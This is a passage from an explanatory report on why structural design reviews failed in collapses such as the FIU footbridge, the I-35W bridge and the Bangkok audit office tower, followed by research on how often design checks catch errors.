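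The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 19 months to find the cause of the collapse. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (NTSB, 2019) relies on a recalculation of the design by engineers from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA).

| Organisation | Role |
|---|---|
| FIU | Owner, with no licensed engineers on its staff |
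| MCM | Contractor, responsible for both design and construction |
| FIGG Bridge Engineers | Designer, working for MCM |
| Louis Berger | Peer reviewer, working for FIGG |
| Bolton, Perez and Associates | Inspector, working for FIU |
| Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) | Owner of the road and supervisor of the project |

### A concrete truss in a single row

A *truss* is a frame of straight members arranged in triangles. The load squeezes some members and stretches others. Engineers usually build trusses from steel, because concrete is weak when stretched, and usually put one on each side of a bridge. FIU's criteria favoured an innovative design, "a distinctive landmark for the region", and FIGG proposed a single concrete truss down the middle. The walkway deck formed the bottom of the truss, a concrete canopy formed the top, and a single row of 12 members joined them.

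The bridge was designed to look as if cables held it up. Ten steel pipes would rise from the canopy to a tall mast, and each sloping member lined up with a pipe, so the members all had different angles and lengths. The pipes would have reduced vibration but carried none of the weight. The NTSB looked for similar bridges and found none.

FIGG used *post-tensioning* to keep the concrete from being pulled apart. Workers run steel rods through ducts in the hardened concrete, stretch them with a hydraulic jack and lock the ends with nuts, so the rods squeeze the concrete. Members 2 and 11 needed this only while transporters carried the span to its piers.

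The bridge had a single row of members, so the failure of any one would bring down the whole span. FIGG nevertheless classed the bridge as having an ordinary number of alternative load paths. The national bridge code recommends designing a structure without alternative load paths for at least 5% more force, though an extra 5% would have been far too little to prevent this collapse.

### The joint at the north end

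Member 11 sloped down at about 32 degrees to the north end of the deck, where it met member 12, a vertical member above the pier. Member 11 carried most of the weight that the pier supported. Like the foot of a ladder leaning against a wall, its lower end pushed outward as well as down. At that angle, the outward push was 1.6 times the downward one.

The builders cast the deck first, let it harden and then cast the members on top. The surface where new concrete meets hardened concrete is a *cold joint*, and the foot of member 11 could slide along it. The steel bars that crossed the surface resisted sliding, and so did the downward force, which clamped the two sides together. With the values FIGG chose, the code's rule for the joint was simple:

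capacity = 0.9 × (force in the steel bars + clamping force)

The 0.9 allows for materials being weaker than expected. FIGG made two errors in applying this rule.

FIGG analysed the bridge with four computer models. A two-dimensional model of the finished bridge gave a sideways push on the north joint of about 8.9 meganewtons (MN; 1 MN is roughly the weight of 100 tonnes). Two three-dimensional models gave less than 4.5 MN. FIGG used the three-dimensional results for every joint in the span without explaining why. After the collapse, four FHWA engineers each modelled the span with different software, and all four got between 8.0 and 8.2 MN for the north joint.

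FIGG's numbers were wrong by at least as much elsewhere. Its figures in the table are the FHWA's results minus the shortfalls that the NTSB reported.

| Joint | Sideways push in FIGG's design | Sideways push found by the FHWA |
|---|---|---|
| South end, at the deck | 6.1 MN | 11.0 MN |
| South end, at the canopy | 6.6 MN | 11.5 MN |
| North end, at the canopy | 0.6 MN | 6.6 MN |
| North end, at the deck (failed) | 4.4 MN | 8.2 MN |

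**Capacity.** The bridge's weight both pushes the north joint sideways and clamps it together. Designers multiply harmful loads by a safety factor, which is 1.25 for weight, but should not do the same to helpful ones. FIGG multiplied the clamping force by 1.25 as well and included the weight of pedestrians, who might not be there. It therefore overestimated the joint's capacity by about 20%. The code limited the clamping force to permanent loads, which do not include pedestrians. It did not explicitly require designers to reduce the weight in this calculation, although the FHWA strongly recommends doing so.

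The joint's true capacity can be worked out from its steel. Its bars had a combined cross-section of about 3,100 square millimetres and could supply 1.3 MN. The NTSB found that the joint needed about 8,400 square millimetres more, for a total nearly four times what it had. A joint with that much steel would just have met the 8.2 MN demand, which implies a clamping force of about 4.3 MN. The joint as designed therefore had a capacity of about 0.9 × (1.3 + 4.3), or 5 MN, and FIGG must have credited it with about 6 MN. The demand error was decisive, because the joint would have failed a check against the correct demand even with FIGG's inflated capacity.

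An engineer could have caught this by hand. Half of the span's weight, about 4.2 MN, had to reach the north pier. If a quarter of that went straight into the pier from the end of the deck and the rest came down member 11, the sideways push would be 1.6 times 3.2 MN, or about 5 MN, before any safety factor. FIGG had designed the joint for 4.4 MN with the safety factors included. The flaw was understandable, in the sense used for the earlier cases, and one of FIGG's own models had already produced a much larger demand.

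Five hollow pipes running through the surrounding concrete weakened the joint further. Four were sleeves for later construction work and one was a drain. Two of the eight main bars were also anchored so that the first crack did not cross them, and therefore did not help resist it. The joint at the south end of the deck was even more overloaded according to calculations, but it sat in a much thicker block of concrete and survived.

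### A review for $61,000

Florida's rules put the bridge in category 2 (unrelated to the British category 2), a class of complex structures that needed a peer review. FDOT's manual described the review as a "comprehensive, thorough independent verification of the original work" and required the reviewer to use different software from the designer's. The manual listed ten things to confirm, including the analysis, the design results and compliance with the national code, but did not mention joints specifically.

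FIGG had not budgeted for an outside reviewer. Its 2015 proposal assigned the review to another FIGG office, but FDOT told the company at a meeting on 30 June 2016 that a separate firm had to do it. FIGG then asked for bids. Louis Berger offered to do the review in ten weeks for $110,000, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000.

On 10 August Louis Berger emailed FIGG to say that its price covered a very thorough scope with independent models, and that a lower fee might mean "less effort/value". It also asked for a chance to make a final offer. By the next day the two firms had agreed on $61,000 for the same scope, to be finished in seven weeks. The formal contract is dated 16 September, three days after Louis Berger certified the foundations.

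Louis Berger built its own computer model, but only of the finished bridge. The model did not cover the construction stages, including the one in which the main span would stand alone over the road. The firm used it to calculate the forces in the members and did not check the joints. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints at the start, but that the designer had not agreed to the necessary budget and time. He said that analysing the construction stages was not part of his scope. He had an obvious interest in blaming the fee. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had changed the scope in the contract, and the code and state guidelines incorporated in the contract required a check of the construction stages.

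Louis Berger's omission of the joints probably mattered more than its omission of the construction stages. FIGG's model of the finished bridge gave a push of 8.9 MN on the north joint, slightly more than the FHWA found for the span standing alone. A sound model of the finished bridge should therefore have given Louis Berger a similarly large force in member 11. The reviewer might have found the error just by multiplying that force by 0.85, the cosine of 32 degrees, to get the push on the joint, and comparing the result with the steel on the drawings.

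Louis Berger nevertheless certified the design. In February 2017 its engineer signed and sealed a letter stating that he had verified the superstructure plans by independent review and that they complied with state and federal requirements. A reader could not tell from the letter that he had not checked the joints.

Louis Berger was also not qualified to do the review. Florida required a firm reviewing complex concrete bridges to employ at least three licensed engineers, each with five years' experience designing them. FDOT had turned down Louis Berger's application in 2013 because its engineers' résumés did not show that experience, but a clerical error led FDOT's website to list the firm as qualified. When FIGG asked, Louis Berger confirmed its status "as the web-site indicates". FIGG could have asked for the official letter of qualification but did not.

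How much the missing qualification contributed is unclear. If the engineer's account is true, he knew that the joints needed analysis, so he did not omit it for lack of knowledge. A firm with more experience of complex concrete bridges might still have insisted on analyzing the joints, or turned down the job at that price.

### What the state checked

FDOT and its consultants reviewed the superstructure plans four times. Thirty-seven people from the university, the state, the county and the FHWA were listed as reviewers. FDOT later described its part as "a high-level review only" and said it neither made calculations nor reviewed FIGG's. It pointed out that the design had a peer review to check the calculations.

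FDOT's engineers raised the right concern almost two years before the collapse. In comments written in June 2016, they told FIGG to pay particular attention to the sideways forces where the members joined the deck and canopy "through all phases of stressing". FDOT had labelled the comments as for information only. FIGG replied that the final design would verify the stresses at each step, and answered several of the other comments by noting that they required no response.

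In September 2016 FDOT also recommended thicker, sloped blocks of concrete where the members met the deck and canopy at the ends of the span. FIGG concluded from its analysis that they were unnecessary, and thought pedestrians might trip over them. FDOT never entered the recommendation as a formal comment, which FIGG would have had to resolve. The blocks were meant to spread the force of the steel tendons in the deck, so it is uncertain how much they would have helped the joint.

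FDOT had two opportunities to discover that the peer review was inadequate. Louis Berger should have submitted a list of its comments and FIGG's responses when the plans were 90% complete. FDOT accepted the superstructure plans without this list, and said after the collapse that the final certificate had served the same purpose. It then accepted the final certificates without checking its own records, which showed that it had rejected Louis Berger. FDOT also reviewed the peer review's paperwork for quality assurance in November 2017, but did not find the problem.

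The university could not make up for this, because it had no engineers to judge the design or the certificate. FDOT had certified FIU to run federally funded projects under a programme that lets local bodies manage their own construction. Between 2014 and 2018 the programme covered 493 projects in Florida, three of them footbridges.

### Nineteen days of cracks

The builders cast the span beside the road, on temporary supports. On 24 February 2018, as workers removed the supports and the span began to carry its own weight, they heard a loud crack. They found a fracture where member 11 met the deck, and a similar one at the south end. Bolton, Perez sent MCM a report on the cracks but marked the wrong locations on the photographs. FIGG noticed the mistake on 7 March and sent its preliminary comments.

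On 10 March, transporters carried the span to its piers. Its twist exceeded FIGG's limit twice on the way, but measurements afterwards showed that it had kept almost exactly the same shape. Workers then released the temporary rods in member 11, as the plans required, and the cracks grew much larger. Those at the north joint became more than 40 times wider than the 0.4 millimetres that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete, and some were 75 to 100 millimetres deep. The foot of member 11 was sliding north, and member 12 was now holding it back, which the designers had never intended.

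MCM emailed photographs to FIGG on the afternoon of 12 March, writing that some of the cracks were rather large and of concern. FIGG replied the next morning: "We do not see this as a safety issue." It recommended inserting shims (thin plates) between the deck and the pier, because the span was resting on four stacks of shims with none directly under the truss. That afternoon FIGG's engineer of record told FDOT by voicemail that the cracks were not a safety concern. An hour later FIGG told MCM the same and recommended tightening the rods in member 11 again.

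FIGG reasoned that because the cracks had grown after workers released the rods, the safest course was to tighten them again. But cracked concrete and stretched steel do not recover when the earlier load is restored, and the span now stood on different supports. Tightening the rods also compressed member 11 along its length, which pushed its foot outward with 1.6 times as much force as it added to the clamping of the joint. Under the code, each extra unit of clamping force adds about one unit of resistance, so the repair used up more of the joint's strength than it added.

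Structural Technologies, the firm that operated the jacks, was the first to question the plan. On 14 March it told MCM that the engineer of record should analyse the bridge before anyone did more work on it. MCM answered that FIGG had already confirmed the cracks were not a safety concern, and asked for a crew as soon as possible.

The engineer of record inspected the cracks in person at about 8 am on 15 March. An hour later he presented FIGG's findings to FIU, FDOT, MCM and Bolton, Perez. According to Bolton, Perez's minutes, he said the cracks looked "more significant in person than on the photographs", a comment that FIGG left out of its own minutes. Bolton, Perez also wrote that FIGG "assured that there was no concern" about the span's safety, whereas FIGG wrote that "no one expressed concern".

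Bolton, Perez learned at this meeting that the crew was already preparing to tighten the rods. It later told the NTSB that it had asked for a peer review of FIGG's repair plan before any work began. It also asked for a written tightening procedure but received only a verbal description. Its specialist post-tensioning inspector was not on site, so it sent one employee to the canopy and another to watch the cracks from the deck. FIGG had told the crew to stop if the cracks grew, but the employee on the deck saw no growth.

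The crew tightened the two rods alternately in small steps, up to 1.25 MN each. They had just finished when the joint burst at 1:46 pm, and the span fell in less than two seconds. Two westbound lanes were closed, but the other six lanes were open. Nobody at the meeting had proposed closing them or propping the span, although FIGG and MCM had each requested lane closures earlier in the project and FDOT had closed the whole road for the move.

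Any of five organisations could have raised the alarm. Florida's rules made the engineer of record responsible for decisions affecting public safety. Bolton, Perez could have sought a road closure together with FDOT and FIU, and FDOT could have ordered one alone. FDOT's standard specifications classed a crack deeper than about 13 millimetres as structural and required the engineer of record to provide a signed evaluation. Instead, the other organisations accepted the design firm's assurance, even though the cracks contradicted its calculations. The Hartford engineers had given similar assurances about a sagging roof, but the Miami span had visibly broken at one end.

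### FIGG's objections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, investigated separately because a worker had died. Its report, *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (Ayub, 2019), concluded that FIGG should have closed the street and had "failed to recognize that the bridge was in danger of collapsing" when it inspected the cracks on the morning of the collapse. OSHA also faulted FIGG for not obtaining all the peer reviews the state required. According to ENR's *OSHA Investigation Slams FIGG for FIU Bridge Collapse*, FIGG rejected the findings as "factually inaccurate".

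FIGG also disagreed with the NTSB on two points. It insisted that the bridge did have spare load paths, because the deck contained many steel tendons and the members contained rods. The NTSB accepted that the parts had some internal backup but replied that the bridge would still fall if one whole member failed. FIGG's engineer of record said that tightening the rods had not changed the design because it only returned the span to an earlier condition, so he had not sought a peer review. This argument is weak because the plans included the rods only for transport, and the joint had broken since they were last tight.

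A better defence of the design is that the builders did not prepare the cold joint as FIGG's calculation assumed. The calculation assumed that they would roughen the hardened deck, with ridges about 6 millimetres high, before casting the members, but the NTSB found that they had not done so under members 11 and 12. The state's standard specifications required some roughening at all such joints. But FIGG's drawings specified the 6-millimetre ridges at other joints and left them out here. The NTSB concluded that even a rough joint would have had too little capacity and "could have failed". Since it wrote only "could", a rougher surface might have kept the bridge up for longer.

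### Penalties and new rules

In September 2018, OSHA announced fines against five companies, including FIGG and MCM, according to the trade blog Construction Junkie. MCM filed for bankruptcy in March 2019, partly because of lawsuits from survivors and victims' families. Slides from NSPE, the US society for licensed engineers, put the growth in claims over the bridge at $42 million to $103 million. The NTSB's report had no direct legal force, because the agency does not assign blame and federal law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages.

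A July 2019 amendment to Florida law requires FDOT to review the design plans of any transport project on, under or over its land, whoever pays for it, to see whether they meet its standards. It does not require the department to recalculate anything, and FDOT had already reviewed the plans for this bridge. FDOT also drafted new rules for local projects, under which a qualified structural engineer should monitor cracks and anyone who finds a danger to the public should report it immediately.

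The NTSB's recommendations went further:

- Peer reviewers of complex bridges should check the design calculations for the forces at every joint.
- A reviewing firm should submit its letter of qualification before it can certify a design.
- When structural cracks first appear during construction, the responsible parties should close the bridge and the road beneath it until supports carry the bridge's full weight.
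- FDOT should monitor and inspect local projects with unusual designs.

The NTSB thought the first of these recommendations might have prevented the collapse if it had been in the manual in 2016. It would at least have made it harder for Louis Berger to leave the joints out of its review and still sign the certificate. But none of the recommendations would stop a designer from choosing its own reviewer or bargaining down the fee.

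## What the failed reviews had in common and where they differed

In each of the five cases, a short calculation on one small part of the structure would have raised the alarm.

| Case | Flaw | Calculation that would have shown it | Who checked | Why they missed it | Later warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt Regency walkways | Weak box-beam joints, which then had to carry twice the load | Adding up the forces on one end of a beam | The engineers' technician, the contractor, the architect, the city | Engineer and fabricator each thought the other had designed the joint | Errors elsewhere in the atrium in 1979 |
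| Citicorp Center | Bolts sized for face winds, apparently without the safety factor for columns | Wind tension minus the squeeze from the building's weight, for every wind direction | The designers' own offices | They considered only face winds, as the building code did | A student's higher figures for corner winds |
| Hartford roof | Long upper bars without effective bracing | Euler's formula with the full length of the bar | Only the designers | They counted the smaller bars as braces | Sag beyond the prediction, bowed bars, a citizen's complaint |
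| Sleipner A | Too little steel across the ends of the tricell walls | Half the water load on the wall | The builder's engineers, two consultants, Veritec | They checked the places that the faulty analysis had flagged | Veritec's doubts about badly shaped elements |
| FIU footbridge | A joint designed for about half its load | The force in member 11 times the cosine of its slope | A peer reviewer and the state | The reviewer left out the joints, and the state trusted the certificate | Nineteen days of cracks |

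The Citicorp row needs a caveat, because the corner winds that alarmed LeMessurier were probably less dangerous than he believed.

All five flaws were at or near joints. Joints are awkward to review because one firm's work often ends there and another's begins. Computer frame models also usually treat a joint as a single point, so they calculate the forces on the joint but not its strength.

### Recurring causes, and the cases that lack them

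At the Hyatt, nobody designed the joint, because nobody thought it was their job. At FIU, the designer got the joint wrong, and nobody took responsibility for checking it. Sleipner A had a milder version of the same problem. One firm supplied the forces, another turned them into reinforcement, and nobody did a separate, detailed analysis of the corner where the walls met. The Hartford design didn't have this problem, because a single firm calculated the forces, chose the bars and drew the joints. The accounts of Citicorp conflict too much to tell whether each of the two offices left the question of corner winds to the other.

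Late changes did harm at the Hyatt and at Citicorp. In both cases a fabricator proposed a sensible simplification, and the engineers accepted it without recalculating the part it affected. The Hyatt joint had violated the code even before the change, so recalculating only the difference would not have been enough. At Hartford and FIU, the flaws were in the original drawings. The decision at FIU to retighten the rods was a late change that no outsider recalculated, but the joint was already failing. On Sleipner A, the designers did repeat their analysis after thickening the corners, but they used the same method that was giving the wrong answers.

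Reviewers shared the designers' assumption most clearly on Sleipner A, where the designers and two consultants accepted the same rule about how far an element could be skewed. The error was a *common-cause miss*, one that several checks miss for the same reason. Brosnan (2008), in *Human Error and Structural Engineering*, argues that shared assumptions are likely whenever engineers check one another, since people with similar training tend to agree about technical questions. He also warns that engineers go wrong when a bad solution seems to have worked before, as the skewed elements had on an earlier platform. Brosnan is a practising engineer who borrows mostly from aviation and gives no measurements of structural reviews, but his description fits this case well.

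The Hyatt and FIU reviews did not fail in this way. Louis Berger built its own model of the FIU footbridge with different software, so it did not depend on FIGG's figures, but it checked only the members and not the connections between them. An independent model can't reveal a fault in a part the reviewer never checks against it.

Engineers at Hartford and FIU explained away physical evidence of problems in their own designs. They plausibly attributed it to simplifications in the calculations at Hartford and to the release of the rods at FIU. Sleipner A showed no such evidence before the final test because its walls had never been under so much pressure. Unlike the engineers at Hartford and FIU, LeMessurier reopened his own calculation and had the tower strengthened.

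In both the Hyatt and FIU cases, a written assurance about a check that nobody had made gave the people who relied on it a reason to stop looking. The four causes do not cover this. The Hyatt's architects received a report that the engineers had checked the walkways, and FDOT received a sealed letter certifying plans whose joints the reviewer had not examined.

### The I-35W bridge, Minneapolis, 2007

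The I-35W bridge, which carried eight lanes of traffic over the Mississippi, opened in 1967 and collapsed on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. Its main section was a steel truss under the road. At each joint, flat sheets of steel called *gusset plates* connected the ends of the members. The NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) found that 24 of these plates were 13 millimetres thick and should have been about 25.

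At the joint that failed first, two diagonals met the horizontal top member. One pushed on the joint and the other pulled on it, and the horizontal parts of the two forces pointed the same way. The plates had to transfer their sum into the top member as shear, which came to more than twice what the design rules allowed. The surviving sheets from the preliminary design contain a different calculation, for the force that passes straight along the top member from one section to the next. That force was much smaller at this joint, so a thin plate looked more than strong enough.

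The design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, knew how to calculate the shear. It had done so for the smaller trusses under the road deck of the same bridge, and for a bridge in Venezuela at about the same time. Neither the firm's successor nor the state could find checked calculations for the main truss joints. The NTSB inferred that nobody had made them, which seems right because so much of the other paperwork survived.

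Former employees' accounts suggest confusion similar to that at the Hyatt. A trainee engineer who drew the joints had worked out a provisional thickness and assumed someone more senior would finish the job. The firm's specialist in steel joints appears on the drawings as the checker, but he concluded from his old timesheets that he had done only preliminary work on the bridge. A third engineer thought he and the trainee had probably made the calculations and that others had rechecked them several times. They were recalling work from more than 40 years earlier, so the details may be wrong.

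The firm's checking procedure could not make up for this. It required the checker to mark corrections on the designer's calculation sheets and return the sheets for the designer to check in turn. It did not require anyone to list the calculations that should exist, so a calculation that nobody had made would never come up for checking.

Federal reviewers did look at a typical joint. They objected to its uneven rivet pattern and to the shape of the members' ends, and the firm changed both, but nobody questioned the thickness of the plates. Brosnan compares peer reviewers with proofreaders, who struggle to catch spelling mistakes and follow the plot at the same time, and recommends separate passes for details and concepts. The drawings also showed a code violation that was easier to spot. The free edge of the plates was 760 millimetres long, and the code allowed only 610 for steel that thin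 unless the designer added a stiffener. A stiffener would not have saved the bridge, but a reviewer who noticed the violation might have looked more closely at the plates.

After the bridge opened, the state made it heavier by thickening the deck in 1977 and enlarging the barriers in 1998. It also calculated how much traffic the bridge could safely carry, known as a *load rating*, in 1979 and 1995, and redid part of the work in 1997, but never included the gusset plates. The national guidance covered members but did not mention connections, and the usual rating software left connections out. The state therefore believed that the weakest part of the bridge was in the southern approach. The NTSB's computer analysis suggests that parts of the plates had begun to deform permanently under the weight of the original bridge alone.

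All this stemmed from a belief that gusset plates are stronger than the members they join. The firm's specialist told investigators that joints are usually stronger than members. URS, a consultant the state hired in 2003 to study the risk of cracking, assumed that the plates met the 1961 code and did not calculate their strength. Experience seemed to support the belief, since the NTSB knew of no earlier highway bridge collapse caused by badly designed gusset plates.

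Brosnan uses the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each stage of a project is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If the holes are in random places, another slice will usually cover the gap. But on I-35W, one belief created the same weakness in almost every stage.

There was also a visible warning. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that gusset plates at the critical joints had bowed by 11 to 25 millimetres. A state inspection engineer noticed this, discussed it with a colleague and concluded "that's original construction", partly because he had learned as a student that gusset plates had safety factors of 2 to 3. He did not record the bowing, because inspection reports were for deterioration, not design problems. The NTSB calculated that the forces during construction were too small to have bent the plates, though it never established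 when they bent. His explanation was possible in principle. After the collapse, the state found distorted plates on another Minnesota bridge, and a consultant it hired concluded that they had probably been that way since construction in 1957.

I-35W therefore fits three of the causes closely and the late-change cause less well. The NTSB found that the critical plates had the same thickness and grade of steel from the earliest documents onwards, so they did not change when the designers switched to a weaker steel for many truss members in 1964. Later additions to the bridge's weight did prompt recalculations, but these left out the critical plates.

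### The State Audit Office tower, Bangkok, 2025

An unfinished 33-storey tower in Bangkok, the future headquarters of Thailand's State Audit Office (SAO), collapsed on 28 March 2025 during a magnitude 7.7 earthquake centred in Myanmar. The collapse killed at least 92 people, and the tower was the only building in Thailand to collapse completely, according to Euronews' *Dezenas de acusados no caso do desabamento de um edifício na Tailândia* (2025).

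The Thai prime minister announced the official findings three months later. There were four of them, according to The Nation's *One year on, no accountability in 2.1bn-baht audit office collapse* (2026):

- The collapse began on floors 1 to 4, when the earthquake put shear on the *shear walls*, which resist sideways forces.
- The concrete in those walls was weaker than the required standard.
- The design did not comply with the law.
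- The reinforcing bars did not extend far enough into the concrete, which weakened the joints.

The SAO repeated these findings in March 2026, saying that the unlawful drawings had produced a building designed for less force than the law required (The Nation, *SAO releases one-year report on building collapse, cites four main causes*, 2026). The SAO had commissioned the tower, so it had a stake in who was blamed, but its report also drew on inspections by four engineering institutions (The Star, *Thai audit office releases report on building collapse, cites four main causes*, 2026). Soon after the collapse, a representative of Thailand's Council of Engineers had told a parliamentary committee that the design was "not in line" with a 2007 building regulation, the Bangkok Tribune reported.

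A reviewer could in principle have found the legal fault by comparing the force the designers allowed for with the force the regulation prescribed, but a design review could not have found the weak concrete. The four findings do not show how much each fault contributed, so the tower might have fallen even with a lawful design.

A late change may also have played a part. The project went through nine revisions, and only the fourth was structurally significant, according to Khaosod English's *Luxury Redesign Under Scrutiny in Fatal Bangkok Building Collapse* (2025). That revision redesigned the lift core and the shear walls. It also moved beams on the lower floors to make room for building services, which altered the lift shaft all the way to the roof. Fulcrum's commentary *Thai State Audit Office Has Only Itself to Blame* adds that one change cut the thickness of the core wall from 30 to 25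 centimetres, which, other things being equal, leaves roughly one-sixth less concrete to resist shear. But the four findings do not establish whether anyone recalculated the walls afterwards, or whether the design complied with the law before the revision, so Bangkok can't be counted as a repeat of the Hyatt failure.

The courts have not yet decided who was responsible. Prosecutors have charged 23 people and companies, including contractors, architects and engineers, with offences such as professional negligence and forgery. Several of the accused have denied wrongdoing. The construction supervisor named on the design-change documents told police that he was not involved and that someone had forged his signature. If that is true, the tower's approvals included another assurance from someone who had not given it.

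In November 2026 a Bangkok court jailed the director of one of the contractors for three years, but only for breaking foreign ownership rules. Witnesses were still testifying in the trial over the collapse, according to The Thaiger's *Chinese director, Thai nominees jailed in SAO building collapse case*.

### Would anyone have seen it beforehand?

Hindsight makes the flaws look easy to find and the missing calculations look like negligence. In *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) review 216 publications and argue that most investigations of structural failures stop when they find "human error". Few ask why the decision made sense to the person who made it. Brosnan also objects to expert witnesses who talk of incompetence and greed, and thinks punishing people afterwards does little to prevent errors.

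Ren and colleagues also quote the Bragg Report, a British inquiry into temporary supports on building sites, which found that hardly any failure involved a problem beyond existing technology. This shows that engineers had the necessary knowledge in nearly every case, but not that a reviewer could have known where to apply it.

In three cases someone raised the right issue before the failure, so these problems could be noticed without hindsight. The Hyatt technician asked about the change from one rod to two. Almost two years before the footbridge fell, Florida's engineers told FIGG to pay attention to the sideways forces at its joints. Veritec questioned the skewed elements on Sleipner A, although it did not single out the tricell walls. All three had only the drawings and documents to go on, and better answers would probably have exposed the flaws.

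The evidence from Hartford and I-35W is weaker, because people noticed a sagging roof at Hartford and a bent plate at I-35W without knowing what they meant. Citicorp suggests that early objections are not always correct. Hartley questioned the tower's strength in corner winds, but later wind studies suggest that those winds were not the main danger.

Investigators also notice the warnings that match the cause of a collapse, while warnings about other problems are forgotten. For years before I-35W fell, Minnesota's engineers had worried about fatigue cracks in its steel. They inspected it more often than federal rules required, budgeted $1.5 million to reinforce the truss members most at risk, and arranged a meeting for 20 August 2007 to decide what to do next. The NTSB found that cracking had nothing to do with the collapse, so an official who had acted on the most prominent warning about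 the bridge would have strengthened the wrong parts.

A reviewer who checks every item doesn't have to guess which one matters. After the I-35W collapse, FHWA engineers applied the shear calculation to nearly every joint in the main trusses, and the weak plates stood out. The design firm had already used the same method on the smaller trusses, so finding the weak plates took no special insight. An item can still be missing from the list, as the sideways bracing was at Hartford, but that is a much narrower problem than picking one joint out of thousands.

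State highway officials told the NTSB that engineers in the 1960s could follow every step of a hand calculation, but a computer printout shows only the results. To check a printout, an engineer has to confirm that the right inputs went into the program, and state reviews normally don't go that far.

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that all seven structures were chosen because they failed or, in Citicorp's case, because the designer thought the building would. Divided responsibility and late changes are common in construction, and most buildings that have them don't fail. The NTSB's survey of other states includes some less dramatic cases. Ten of the 14 states had approved bridge designs that later proved deficient, and in most cases the errors were found during construction.

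One of those bridges, begun in 2003, had a hollow concrete beam with a middle wall and two sloping outer walls. The designer assumed that each wall would carry a third of the load, but the middle one carried 40%. Inspectors saw cracks when the bridge was about 40% complete. The state brought in a second firm, which found the design error and then reviewed the designer's corrections.

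## How often design checks catch errors

Collapses show how design checks fail, but they cannot reveal a check's *detection rate*, which is the share of the errors present that it finds. Any design flaw that brings down a structure is by definition one that the checks missed. When a reviewer spots a weak joint on a drawing, the designer corrects it and usually nobody records the correction.

Three quantities determine how many design errors end in a collapse:

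collapses = errors made × share that checks miss × share of missed errors that bring a structure down

Suppose engineers in one country make 10,000 serious errors a year, checks miss 10% of them, and 1 in 100 of the missed errors causes a collapse. That country will have 10 collapses a year. It will also have 10 if checks miss half of the errors and only 1 in 500 of the missed errors causes a collapse. Either way, investigators would find that checks had failed in all 10 cases.

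Researchers have collected records of failures, simulated designers at work, and measured how well people find errors in other kinds of calculation, but none of this gives a firm detection rate for structural designs. The best measurements come from spreadsheets and software. They suggest that one careful checker finds about half of the errors present and that a well-organised team finds up to 80%.

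### What failure records show

In 1976 Matousek and Schneider published a study of 800 failures from insurance companies' files, which became the starting point for many later surveys. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, reports that Matousek and Schneider concluded that effective control could have prevented many of the failures. Stewart and Melchers also wrote that adequate checking could have averted many failures that began with a design error. These judgements, made with hindsight, mean that some check would have exposed the flaw, but an ordinary reviewer might not have made it. Insurers also have no files on flaws that a reviewer caught in time.

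Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch collections with 741 cases in total. One came from reports in a construction newspaper and another from arbitrators' rulings in building disputes. The third came from ABC, a confidential system through which anyone in the industry could report a mistake, including one that had done no harm.

| | Newspaper reports | Arbitration rulings | Confidential reports |
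|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 401 | 151 | 189 |
| Main cause arose during design | 15% | 26% | 61% |
| Discovered when the structure was in use | 67% | 67% | At most 23% |
| No damage | Under 10% | Under 10% | 84% |

The design phase accounts for about 35% of failures on average, but the share varies fourfold between sources. Newspapers report collapses and arbitration deals with damage, so errors that someone caught on paper rarely appear in either. The confidential reports are quite different because local building control officers, whose job is to find errors before they do harm, sent in nearly 70% of them.

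In the confidential reports, design was the main cause in 61% of the cases, but people discovered only 27% of all the mistakes during the design phase. Any mistake they discovered that early must have arisen in design, so at most 27 of every 61 design mistakes, or 44%, came to light before construction started. The rest got past every check up to that point. This rough calculation doesn't give a detection rate, because designers seldom report errors they corrected at their own desks, and errors that nobody notices go unreported.

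The Architecture and Engineering Performance Information Center in Maryland also tried to collect such records in the 1980s, but it closed after some years for lack of funding.

### How often designers make errors

Researchers know more about how often people make errors in routine design work. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) used error rates for small tasks to simulate an engineer designing a concrete beam in eleven steps, such as looking up limits in the building code, calculating the depth of the beam, reading the amount of steel from a chart and choosing the bars. At each step, random numbers determined whether the engineer made an error and how large it was. Repeating the simulation many times gave the share of simulated designs that contained errors.

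If a result looked unreasonable, the simulated engineer also redid that step, then several earlier ones, and finally the whole design if necessary. The last column of the table shows how much this self-correction helped, based on the number of errors of each type before and after it.

| Task | Chance of an error | Errors that self-correction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation with one step | 1.3% | Not used in this design |
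| Calculations with two to six steps | 2.6% to 7.7% | 87% |
| Reading a value from a chart | 2.0% | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 1.3% | 30% |
| Choosing the right size from a list | 1.4% | 1% |

Self-correction raised the share of error-free designs from 86% to 93%. It worked well on calculations because a misplaced decimal point makes a beam ten times too large or too small, which the engineer notices. Misread tables are harder to notice because the engineer usually picks a value next to the right one, and the resulting beam looks normal.

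The error rates are based on limited evidence. The rate for calculations came from a survey of engineering students, though other researchers had found similar rates. The rate for charts came from tests of professional engineers. Stewart reports that real data had supported the method in an earlier study of load calculations, and his results changed little when he raised or lowered the error rates by half.

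The model's assumptions about the kinds of error matter more. Stewart studied slips, which are unintended errors such as a wrong keystroke, and left out mistaken decisions such as choosing the wrong combination of loads. He also assumed that an engineer could not skip a step and still finish the design, but the designers of the Hyatt walkways and the I-35W bridge did skip one. Finally, his simulated engineer accepted any beam depth within 50% of the correct one, which assumes some knowledge of the right answer, whereas real engineers have to rely on experience.

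### Adding a supervisor

de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a beam in a Dutch office building and added a supervisor. The designer, and then the supervisor, compared the result with what each thought realistic and had the work redone if it fell outside that range. After two attempts, the wrong value stayed in the design. This resembles an overview check more than an independent recalculation.

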